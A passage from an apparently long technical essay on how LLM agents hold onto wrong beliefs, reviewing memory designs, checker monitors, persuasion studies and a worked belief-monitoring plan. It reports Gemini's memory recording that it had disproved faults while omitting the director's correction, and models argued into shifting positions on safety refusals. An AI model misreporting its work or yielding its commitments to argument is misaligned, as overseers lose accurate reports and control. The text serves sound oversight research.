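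Searches that fail the condition behave like copying in the noisy voter model, because the agent reads a note and writes another that agrees with it. Suppose 20 percent of the server agent's new notes come from searches, but three quarters of those searches could only have confirmed the note that prompted them. The effective value of *u* is then 5 percent. For a memory of 20 notes, this is below the threshold of 1 in 11, and recovery takes 400 updates instead of 100.

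A second copy of the same model is a harder case. If it reads the first agent's notes, its agreement is largely another form of copying. If it sees only the original evidence, its answer is independent of the first agent's history but not of the biases the two copies share. Then *r* is how often the model gets such questions right. If *r* is 0.3, consulting additional fresh copies moves the memory towards the wrong answer faster.

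Using a different model helps less than one might expect. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) cites Wenger and Kenett's finding that the outputs of different language models resembled one another far more than people's did. Similar wording doesn't prove that two models make the same mistakes, so an engineer should measure how often they are wrong together on questions with known answers. A person isn't automatically an outside source either, because an operator who knows about the crashes only from the agent's daily report can do little more than repeat it.

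*Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can learn reliably from its own thinking only if at least one stage of the loop is anchored outside the model. Its examples include keeping only chains of reasoning that reach a known correct answer, and running a program to see whether it works. In both, the model produces the attempt but can't influence how it is judged. Switching off the database for a night would give the server agent a similar outside check.

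## Memory and supervision designs that have been tested

Researchers have built several memory and supervision designs to stop an agent's mistakes from lasting. The usual evidence for such a design is that agents complete more tasks with it, but they can do so by retrieving better notes or using more computation, without giving up a wrong belief. A test of recovery has to start with a wrong belief, make contrary evidence available, and check what the agent believes and does afterwards. Most of the results below come from tests that don't do all three.

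### Keeping rival conclusions in memory

BeliefMem, the system proposed in *Belief Memory*, stores several possible conclusions about the same question. In the earlier example of calls to API X that time out, a language model reads the observation, lists the conclusions it supports, such as "failed" and "temporarily limited", and gives each a strength Δ between 0 and 1. A new conclusion enters the memory with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. If a later observation supports it, the software raises its probability *p*:

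*p*′ = min(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

If an observation supports a rival conclusion instead, the software lowers *p* to 0.25 and archives the old value. When the agent next looks up API X, it sees up to four conclusions with their probabilities, including "temporarily limited" as well as "failed".

The limit of 0.99 prevents certainty, but the cut to 0.25 is crude. A conclusion supported by a hundred observations falls to 0.25 after one contrary observation, and a new rival starts at 0.7 or more. Under Bayes' rule, a fall from 0.99 to 0.25 would take an observation about 300 times more likely if the conclusion is false than if it is true. The cut makes both wrong and right conclusions easy to dislodge.

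The main test with agents used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. An agent with BeliefMem completed 59.9 percent of them, compared with 54.0 percent for the best rival memory and 22.4 percent for no memory. When the researchers kept only the most probable conclusion for each question, success fell to 28.7 percent. When they kept all the conclusions but hid the probabilities, it was 51.8 percent, so most of the benefit came from seeing the alternatives. Because the researchers built the memory once, from expert demonstrations, before the evaluation, the scores don't show what happens when an agent's own mistakes feed back into its memory.

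A second experiment, which comes closer to testing recovery, started with 102 false entries that the agent would retrieve ahead of the correct conclusion. For each entry, the researchers prepared five accurate and five misleading observations, then updated the memory ten times with observations drawn from these. BeliefMem ended up ranking the correct conclusion above the false one nearly twice as often as a memory that stores single conclusions, and took 4.75 updates on average. New evidence can therefore move a false entry below the correct one, but the researchers supplied that evidence, and they scored the ranking of entries rather than the agent's actions. Agent 12, the island agent that gave up on jumping, would never have produced the observations that BeliefMem needs to correct an entry.

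### Discarding rules after use

Wang and colleagues designed Anti-Persistence, a memory that records what the agent did, what it observed and whether it succeeded, but stores no general lessons. The design is meant to limit error reproduction, in which a stored rule shapes the records from which the agent later infers the same rule.

For each new task, the software first looks up up to ten similar attempts and compares four methods of using past experience. It can show the agent the raw records, extract patterns of action from successes, write a plan based on successes, or write warnings based on failures. It chooses the method that has worked best on similar tasks, with a bonus for methods it has rarely tried. It then retrieves about five records, and a language model writes guidance if the chosen method requires it. After the task, the software saves the new record and deletes the guidance.

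Wang and colleagues tested Anti-Persistence with three models on household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments. After ten rounds of learning, it averaged 59.9 percent on new tasks, compared with 53.5 percent for a memory of records alone, 49.0 percent for one of inferred rules, and 49.3 percent for one with both. It scored highest in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. In the other two, both with Gemma-4-31B, it scored 97.3 percent on household tasks against 98.0 for Reflexion, an older method that has agents write down lessons from their failures, and 54.1 percent on science tasks against 56.3 for the memory with both records and rules. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

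The most informative comparison changed only what happened to the guidance after use:

| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing guidance was harmful in all four cases, and much more so for the weaker model. This is good evidence against keeping inferred rules by default, but nobody measured the agents' beliefs or checked whether an agent gave one up, so it isn't evidence of recovery.

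Feedback can still pass through the records, which show what the agent did under guidance that has since been deleted. It can also pass through the log of which ways of using experience worked, since that log steers later choices. The benchmark software marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the server agent has no equivalent. If the server agent marked its own diagnoses, it would record a wrong belief in memory as a success.

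### Checking updates and redirecting the search

PoS, the framework from Luo and colleagues whose health score appeared earlier, intervenes while the agent works. After each action, the agent drafts an update to its record of the world. A second component, the Belief Sentinel, looks for entries that contradict each other, the latest observation or earlier evidence. It reports any problems to the agent, which weighs them against the evidence and revises the draft before saving it.

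When the health score raises an alarm, the software adds instructions that depend on the type of trap:

- In a static trap, where the record has stopped changing, it tells the agent not to repeat the action that had no effect.
- In a cycle, it blocks one of the repeated moves.
- In drift, where only irrelevant parts of the record change, it directs the agent back to the open question.

A further instruction depends on what is missing. If the agent needs information, it must look for evidence that distinguishes between the remaining explanations. If it needs to get something done, it must take an action that changes the relevant part of the world. The instructions apply until the health score recovers.

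PoS scored highest on all four sets of tasks with all three models tested. The table gives the range across models, in percentage points:

| Tasks | Lead over best rival | Loss without checking | Loss without trap diagnosis and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 1.5 to 16.4 | 2.2 to 14.9 | 4.5 to 15.7 |
| Office and data work | 3.4 to 5.0 | 6.9 to 11.8 | 4.8 to 8.2 |
| Diagnosing software failures | 8.7 to 10.7 | 1.9 to 7.8 | 4.9 to 6.8 |
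| Medical diagnosis | 3.0 to 5.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 2.7 to 4.0 |

Checking mattered least in medical diagnosis, where recovery was clearly more useful. In a test with Qwen3.7-Plus, Luo and colleagues also replaced the tailored instructions with a general prompt to recover. The tailored version did better on all four sets of tasks, so the benefit didn't come from the interruption alone. Some of PoS's lead over rival methods may still come from extra computation, since on software failures it used about five times as many tokens as an agent that simply reread its full history.

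In the earlier case of the slow requests, PoS classified the case as static and then required evidence that would distinguish waiting for a database from processing inside the service. The agent obtained processor measurements, combined them with its knowledge of the service's memory management, and reached the correct diagnosis. The agent recovered from a stalled search, but it had been undecided rather than wrong. PoS never starts a recovery for a question that the agent has closed.

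### An observer outside the agent

Nexus, proposed in *Let It Go*, more directly targets a wrong belief that an agent already treats as settled. It uses three components separate from the agent doing the task. An Observer logs the agent's actions, a WorldMap keeps a structured record of the task's state, and a Mentor compares the agent's claims with this evidence and intervenes when they don't match. For example, if the server agent reports that the database failed at 2 a.m., but the Observer's log shows that the agent never opened the database's records for that night, the Mentor could tell it to read them before continuing.

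According to preliminary results, Nexus can shorten the time an agent spends on a wrong path and improve its recovery from mistaken task states. Those are the right outcomes to measure, but an engineer would also need to know how often the Mentor interrupts an agent that is right before relying on the design.

### Which mechanism each design breaks

The four designs differ in how well they address the three mechanisms from the earlier sections.

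| Design | Double counting | Lack of testing | Evidence read but ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefMem | No, repeated evidence keeps raising the probability | Weakly, since alternatives stay visible but nothing requires a test | Yes, if the model extracts the right conclusion |
| Anti-Persistence | Partly, since it stores no summaries but related records can repeat one error | Not directly | Partly, since the model rereads old records without old conclusions |
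| PoS | Possibly, since it records where claims came from, but no test isolates this | Yes, while the question is open | Yes, by checking updates against observations |
| Nexus | No specific remedy | Only if the Mentor asks for a test | Yes, by comparing claims with evidence |

For an agent like Agent 12, which no longer tries an action, a scheduled retry is a more direct remedy than any of these. Combining two designs that work well separately can also lower success. In one of Wang and colleagues' additional tests, having GPT-5.5 vet new rules before they entered a memory of inferred rules raised shopping success from 38.7 to 46.0 percent, but adding a fixed set of these vetted rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0 to 44.0 percent.

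### Whether a checker shares the agent's mistake

A checker that reads only the agent's account can accept the agent's false premise, as in narrative lock-in. A checker that reads the evidence can still misinterpret it in the same way the agent did, and this is more likely if both use the same model.

PoS reduces the first risk because the Sentinel sees the observations, but it doesn't reduce the second. In every experiment, the Sentinel and the agent used the same model, and the agent decided how to respond to the Sentinel's objections. Results were worse without checking, which shows that a model can catch some of its own errors on a second look, but not that it can catch errors that come from its own background beliefs. Luo and colleagues report that in many wrong medical diagnoses, the agent had received the correct information but lacked the knowledge to interpret it. A checker built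 on the same model would probably lack that knowledge too.

Suppose half of an agent's wrong updates are slips, which the checker catches 80 percent of the time at each audit, and half come from a shared false assumption, which it never catches. After three independent audits, fewer than 1 percent of the slips remain, but all of the shared errors do. The audits look successful because they have removed almost half of the mistakes, but further audits will miss nearly all of the rest.

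Using a different model for the checker can help, but GPT-5.5's vetting shows that it isn't enough. Some of the harmful rules may have been sound as written but wrong for the next task, which a checker can't easily predict when a rule enters memory. To measure the problem, an engineer can give each candidate checker the agent's confirmed past mistakes, along with the original evidence, and count how many it flags.

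### Beliefs that move too easily

All four designs are meant to make beliefs easier to correct. If beliefs become too easy to change, an agent may revise them because of whatever it has read recently.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, had them talk or read, and then asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of action implied a position. The conversations covered moral dilemmas and requests that one model had accepted and another had refused for safety reasons. GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its stated positions after ten rounds of debate, and 72.7 percent when its partner tried to persuade it with relevant facts. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 24.9 and 27.2 percent.

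Reading alone had a smaller effect. Models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, then answered questions on topics such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its stated positions and GPT-5 changed 13.5 percent. Stated positions tended to move in the political direction of the text, which random variation wouldn't explain, though it may account for some of the changes.

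Grok 4 changed 90 percent of its positions on ten selected topics after reading conservative texts, and the figure was the same when Geng and colleagues blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each topic. The method selected sentences by similarity of meaning, so it could have missed relevant ones. This is still the most worrying result, because it suggests that the general tone of the text moved the model more than any argument about the topic did. Changing positions for this reason does not make an agent more responsive to evidence than never changing them.

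Stated positions and actions also moved by different amounts. After doing its own web research, GPT-5 changed only 1.7 percent of its stated positions but 9.9 percent of its actions. During persuasion, stated positions shifted within the first few rounds, while actions kept shifting as the conversation went on. Geng and colleagues measured both immediately afterwards, so the shifts may fade. The models are also more than a year old. Changing a moral view after a good argument isn't necessarily a fault.

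In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuading an agent on one subject affects its later work on another. They argued an agent out of its position on a topic such as climate engineering, then gave it an unrelated coding or web research task. After persuasion, agents spent 56 percent longer on web research and visited 16 percent more sites than after a neutral conversation of the same structure.

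Those figures overstate the effect of persuasion. Agents visited 2.42 sites on average after persuasion and 2.47 with no prior conversation. Only the neutral conversation differed much, at 2.08. The effect was also similar whether or not the agent had changed its position, and models or personas that were easier to persuade didn't reliably show larger effects. GPT-4.1-nano, the main model tested, changed its position and kept the new one in 52 percent of trials even without any persuasive tactic, compared with 63 to 69 percent with one. *Understanding Persuasion in Long-Running Agents*, another version of the paper, calls the effects of persuasion during a task "weak and inconsistent" in its abstract, which seems fairer.

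In the same paper, Jeong and colleagues got a clearer result from a simpler experiment, in which they wrote a belief directly into the agent's context just before the research task. These agents averaged 3.18 searches, compared with 4.35 after a neutral statement and 4.42 after a statement of disbelief, with 250 runs per condition. An agent that begins every session by reading its own conclusions is in a similar position, so its notes may make it search less. But the models were small and the runs short, and Jeong and colleagues leave long-running agents to future work.

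### What to hold steady

In *The malleable mind* (AIhub, 2026), an article about the reading and debate experiments, Geng asks which of a model's beliefs should change over time and which should stay fixed. In *AutoPersonas*, Li (2026) describes a similar tension for agents that have to keep a long-lived character recognisable while adapting to new evidence.

One workable approach for a deployed agent is to separate facts from commitments. The cause of the crashes is a fact, and logs can show that the agent is wrong about it. Commitments are the deployer's decisions, such as whose instructions the agent follows, which servers it may restart without approval, and that it must report its own errors. Only the deployer should change these, because no log can disprove them. The debates with GPT-5 suggest that argument alone can change a model's position on such questions, including whether to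 answer a request that another model refused. It is therefore safer to keep commitments in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session but can't edit.

Many instructions combine a factual claim with a rule, such as "The database is unreliable, so never restart it without approval." If the deployer locks the whole sentence, the claim becomes a permanent anchor, like the one that kept the server agent's credence at 0.75 despite all later evidence. The deployer should lock only the rule, so that the agent can still revise the claim. "Check the database first" is phrased as a rule, but it depends on a belief about what usually fails, so the agent should be able to revise it too.

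An agent can still break a locked commitment if it gets a fact wrong. For example, an agent that wrongly concludes that a server is only a test copy may restart it while believing that it has kept its commitment. Any factual belief that would make a commitment stop applying should therefore need confirmation from outside the belief loop. The standard of evidence should also be fixed, because every factual belief becomes easier to change if someone can talk the agent into accepting weaker evidence.

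A deployer can test this division between factual beliefs and commitments on copies of the agent. Some copies receive a well-written argument with no new evidence, which should change neither their factual beliefs nor their commitments. Others receive strong, true evidence against a factual belief, which should change only that belief and whatever depends on it.

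## A worked monitoring plan for a long deployment

Suppose a research agent is looking for a coating that protects steel from seawater. It reads papers, runs simulations, tells a laboratory robot which samples to put in which tank, and rereads its own notes at every step. A run of 10,000 steps takes about five weeks. The agent's beliefs and costs are invented. The figures below for how often beliefs get stuck and how often tests err are also illustrative, unless they come from a named source.

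### Choosing the beliefs to track

By step 4,000, the agent's notes contain hundreds of claims, too many for its operator to test. The ones to watch are those that many notes and plans rely on but that seldom get a real test, meaning one whose result could count against them. A rough score for each belief multiplies the number of notes and plans that rely on it by the number of steps since its last real test. A belief that supports 200 notes but passed a test ten steps ago scores 2,000, while one that supports 25 notes and was last tested at step 640 scores 84,000.

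The operator picks 20 beliefs, mostly the highest scorers, and includes any that could lead to an irreversible action. Three entries in this *belief register* might be:

| Belief | Notes relying on it | Credence | Independent sources | Last real test | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor in tank 2 reads correctly | 60 | 0.97 | 1 | Step 0 | A hand-held meter differs by more than 5% |
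| Zinc coatings fail within three days | 25 | 0.95 | 1 | Step 640 | Zinc-coated steel lasts much longer |
| The simulation ranks coatings correctly | 40 | 0.85 | 2 | Step 3,100 | Tank results put five coatings in a clearly different order |

Eleven notes support the zinc belief, but they all come from one batch of samples, so the belief has one source. The operator has to count sources from the original records because a note's wording is a poor guide to where it came from. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited personal assistants and found that 86 to 100 percent of stored proposals that users had never acknowledged appeared in memory as confirmed information.

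The operator fills in the last column before running any test, so that nobody can explain away an awkward result afterwards. The register stays outside the agent's memory, and ordinary software starts the checks, because an agent may not follow instructions stored in its memory. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) describes an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work side by side for months. Claude Opus 4.7 sent duplicate feedback even though its memory included an instruction to check for duplicates, and it concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves".

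### How often to check

At each check, the software restores two copies of the agent for every tracked belief, shows both copies strong evidence against that belief, and lets each work for two more steps. This is a quick version of the checkpoint test described earlier. For 20 beliefs, each check uses as much computing as 80 ordinary steps.

Suppose a check catches 80 percent of stuck beliefs, and *T* is the number of steps between checks. A belief that gets stuck at a random moment waits *T*/2 steps on average for the first check. The expected number of misses before a catch is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each miss adds another *T* steps:

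average time stuck = *T*/2 + 0.25*T* = 0.75*T*

With a check every 500 steps, this is 375 steps, or about 31 hours.

Now suppose that one of the 20 beliefs (5 percent) is stuck at a typical check. Each check removes 0.8 of a stuck belief on average, so the same number must get stuck between checks, which makes 16 over the whole run. If each one wastes an eighth of the agent's work while it lasts, the costs in steps are:

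| Check every | Testing | Average time stuck | Work wasted | Total cost | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 steps | 3,200 | 188 | 375 | 3,575 | 29% |
| 500 steps | 1,600 | 375 | 750 | 2,350 | 46% |
| 1,000 steps | 800 | 750 | 1,500 | 2,300 | 64% |
| 2,000 steps | 400 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 3,400 | 80% |

The total is lowest at about 730 steps, but it hardly differs between 500 and 1,000. The operator chooses 500 because a wrong belief can do damage besides wasting work. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the damage, so a belief that does four times as much harm should be checked twice as often.

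The last column assumes that a check also raises an alarm for 5 percent of sound beliefs. When checks are more frequent, each one finds fewer stuck beliefs but raises about as many false alarms, so a smaller share of the alarms is real.

The 375-step average also assumes that each check has an independent 80 percent chance of catching a stuck belief. If the first check instead catches 80 percent of stuck beliefs and later checks can never catch the rest, those remain until the end of the run, and the average rises to about 1,200 steps. Changing the evidence from one check to the next makes it less likely that the same beliefs are missed every time.

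### When to believe an alarm

With 5 percent of beliefs stuck, 1,000 tests cover 50 stuck beliefs and 950 sound ones. The tests raise 40 correct alarms and 47.5 false ones, so only 46 percent of alarms are real. Over the whole run, the operator would get about 19 false alarms, or roughly one per check.

Suppose the operator requires a second, independent test with the same error rates. It confirms 32 of the 40 correct alarms and 2.4 of the false ones, so 93 percent of confirmed alarms are correct, and the run produces about one false alarm in total. But the two tests together catch only 64 percent of stuck beliefs per check, which raises the average time stuck from 375 to 531 steps.

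The operator can avoid much of the harm from this delay by responding in two stages. After the first alarm, the operator freezes only the actions that depend on the belief, which is easy to undo, and may change the memory only after the second. Similarly, the monitor in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) can pause a session and alert the user, who lets the work continue if the alarm was false.

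The 93 percent figure holds only if the tests err independently, and two language models judging the same evidence usually don't. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs of judges' errors, which made nine judges worth about 2.18 independent ones. If the errors of the operator's two tests were equally correlated, the tests would catch 70 percent of stuck beliefs, but only 64 percent of confirmed alarms would be real. That correlation comes from judging short texts, so it is only a rough guide to tests of beliefs.

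*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors. Hard questions may explain some of these errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found 38 items in one dataset that all 32 judges got wrong, where fewer than one would be expected if the judges erred independently, but it notes that unusually hard items could also cause this.

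Repeating the same test is even weaker. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), a judge looked for cases where an agent had acted on outdated information. Two passes of that judge agreed at 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but a judge from another model family agreed with it at only 0.37.

A checker can also share the agent's expectations. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, working in the AI Village, found messages it had sent the day before, didn't remember them and suspected an impersonator. GLM-5.2, which was looking after the other agents' well-being, accepted this explanation. In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, floomf2653 traces the messages through timestamped recordings and argues that GLM-5.2 had already described related messages as a pressure campaign, so the false report fitted its theory.

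For the coating agent, the second test should therefore use different evidence and a different measurement. *STALE* separates three abilities: noticing that a belief is out of date, rejecting a question that presupposes it, and acting on the new state without being prompted. If the first test measures the copies' stated credence in the zinc belief, the second can place another report in the laboratory's files and count how many zinc samples the copies order. No model has to judge that result. Both tests still use the same checkpoint, so a missing file could distort both results.

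### Responding to a confirmed alarm

At step 4,500, both tests raise an alarm for the zinc belief. The software first freezes the actions that depend on that belief, including a large order for a copper-based primer. The agent continues its other work.

The operator then runs the full test on copies of the agent. Twenty of them receive an old laboratory report that the agent has never opened, describing zinc-coated steel that lasted two weeks. Eighteen still exclude zinc, but most fresh copies of the model do not when given only the original evidence and the report. The notes are therefore the likely cause.

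To find the mechanism, the operator reads what the eighteen copies wrote. The copies opened the report but set it aside because "eleven earlier findings" contradicted it. Those findings all came from one batch, which the copies were counting eleven times. The original record also shows that the robot had applied the coating to wet steel.

The repair has to cover everything the agent derived from the belief. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws all of these derived items before repairing any of them, and restores only those that pass validation. With complete records of what influenced what, this reduced exposure to invalid memories to zero, compared with 70 to 94 percent in systems without this kind of repair. *MemTX* (2026) handles derived items by type, revoking beliefs, setting summaries aside for rebuilding, and reversing actions where possible. It can't repair a conclusion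 if nobody recorded where it came from.

The operator withdraws the eleven notes and the rankings based on them, then adds a note: "One batch failed on wet steel. Dry steel has not yet been tested." The old text stays in an archive, as in *PACMI* (2026), so that someone can trace the error later. The agent's current context may still contain the old conclusion, and *State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that recovery must restore the context as well as the stored files.

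A successful repair may not last. Choi and colleagues followed a memory in which the agent's location was corrected but later became wrong again, although the agent hadn't moved. In the AI Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept mistaking its own misclicks for faults in its computer. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz) reports that the project's director corrected it on day 252, and that its memory then described its lists of faults as "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". By day 262, according to Pillay (2026) in TIME, Gemini was again convinced that its environment was broken.

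Other agents took nine minutes to talk Gemini out of a related belief, that a hostile adversary was working against it. AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, a post from July 2026, reports that the correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later, but that Gemini had begun to treat everything as a bug instead. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a model-written summary from November that may contain errors, says Gemini's retraction "didn't hold for long". The operator of the coating agent therefore retests after 500 steps and again after 3,000 (about ten days), and checks which samples the agent orders as well as its notes.

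The last step is to record the evidence, the repair and the outcome where the agent can't edit them. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe a case in which a human volunteer failed to reproduce faults that Gemini 3 Pro had reported. Gemini's memory recorded that Gemini had disproved the faults and omitted the director's intervention. Over several runs, the operator can use the records to replace the assumed error rates with measured ones.

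### A false alarm and a missed case

At step 6,000, the first test raises an alarm for the belief that the simulation ranks coatings correctly, because two copies kept trusting the simulation after seeing tank results that reversed its ranking of two coatings. The software freezes the orders that depend on the simulation. In the second test, the copies see results that rank five coatings clearly differently and stop relying on the simulation, so the operator lifts the freeze. The simulation had predicted almost equal lifetimes for the two coatings in the first test, so the reversal was weak evidence and the copies were right to keep trusting the simulation. The operator records a false alarm and replaces the evidence used in that test.

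The plan misses a fault in the tank 2 sensor, which starts reading 10 percent too high at step 5,200. At every later check, the copies receive a message that the sensor is faulty, and they stop trusting it at once. The belief that the sensor is reliable therefore passes each check, but the running agent never compares the sensor's readings with anything else. A technician discovers the fault at step 8,700, after 3,500 steps of bad data.

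The quick check left out the part of the checkpoint test in which copies must find the evidence themselves. Adding that part would help, but for a belief this important, it is simpler to have the technician compare the sensor with a meter every 1,000 steps, whatever the agent believes.

### Comparing the assumptions with real deployments

None of these field accounts measures how many of an agent's beliefs are stuck, so the 5 percent is still a guess, and the true figure could be much higher. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* found that one assistant, Hermes, kept outdated values after a revision in 27 to 47 percent of cases, although an agent won't necessarily act on everything it stores. If 30 percent of the coating agent's beliefs were stuck, 87 percent of alarms from a single test would be real, and a second test would add little. If only 1 percent were stuck, 14 percent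 of those alarms would be real. The operator should therefore run the full test on a random sample of beliefs before setting the alarm rule.

The false alarm rate may be higher than 5 percent at first. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that ran for 23 days with automatic safety checks, which rejected or flagged for revision 37 percent of the 4,835 items they examined. Brady attributes the high rate to development work, such as adjusting thresholds, and doesn't report how many of these decisions were mistaken.

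People also learn to ignore alarms when there are too many. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) reports on eight months of work by a coding agent whose memory system warned about outdated claims. The warnings originally appeared on about four in five of the relevant requests, and readers learned to skim them. After Helwig tightened the rules, the system added reminders or warnings to three of 14 such requests over ten days, and he judged all of these additions relevant. The sample is tiny, and he no longer has the data behind the earlier rate.

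Helwig's larger record covers 78,933 runs of the small programs that maintain the memory. Only 85 failed, 84 of them in the first three weeks. This shows that the programs ran, but not whether the memories were true. Helwig's programs write a log entry before they start work, so a missing run leaves a visible gap. A belief monitor needs the same protection because a check that never ran can look like one that found nothing.

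Brady and Helwig each describe a single deployment of a system they built, without a comparison group. Helwig has published a protocol for switching the warnings off for 14 days while still logging when they would have appeared. An operator could test whether acting on belief alarms improves the agent's work by running the same comparison on a deployment where mistakes do little harm.
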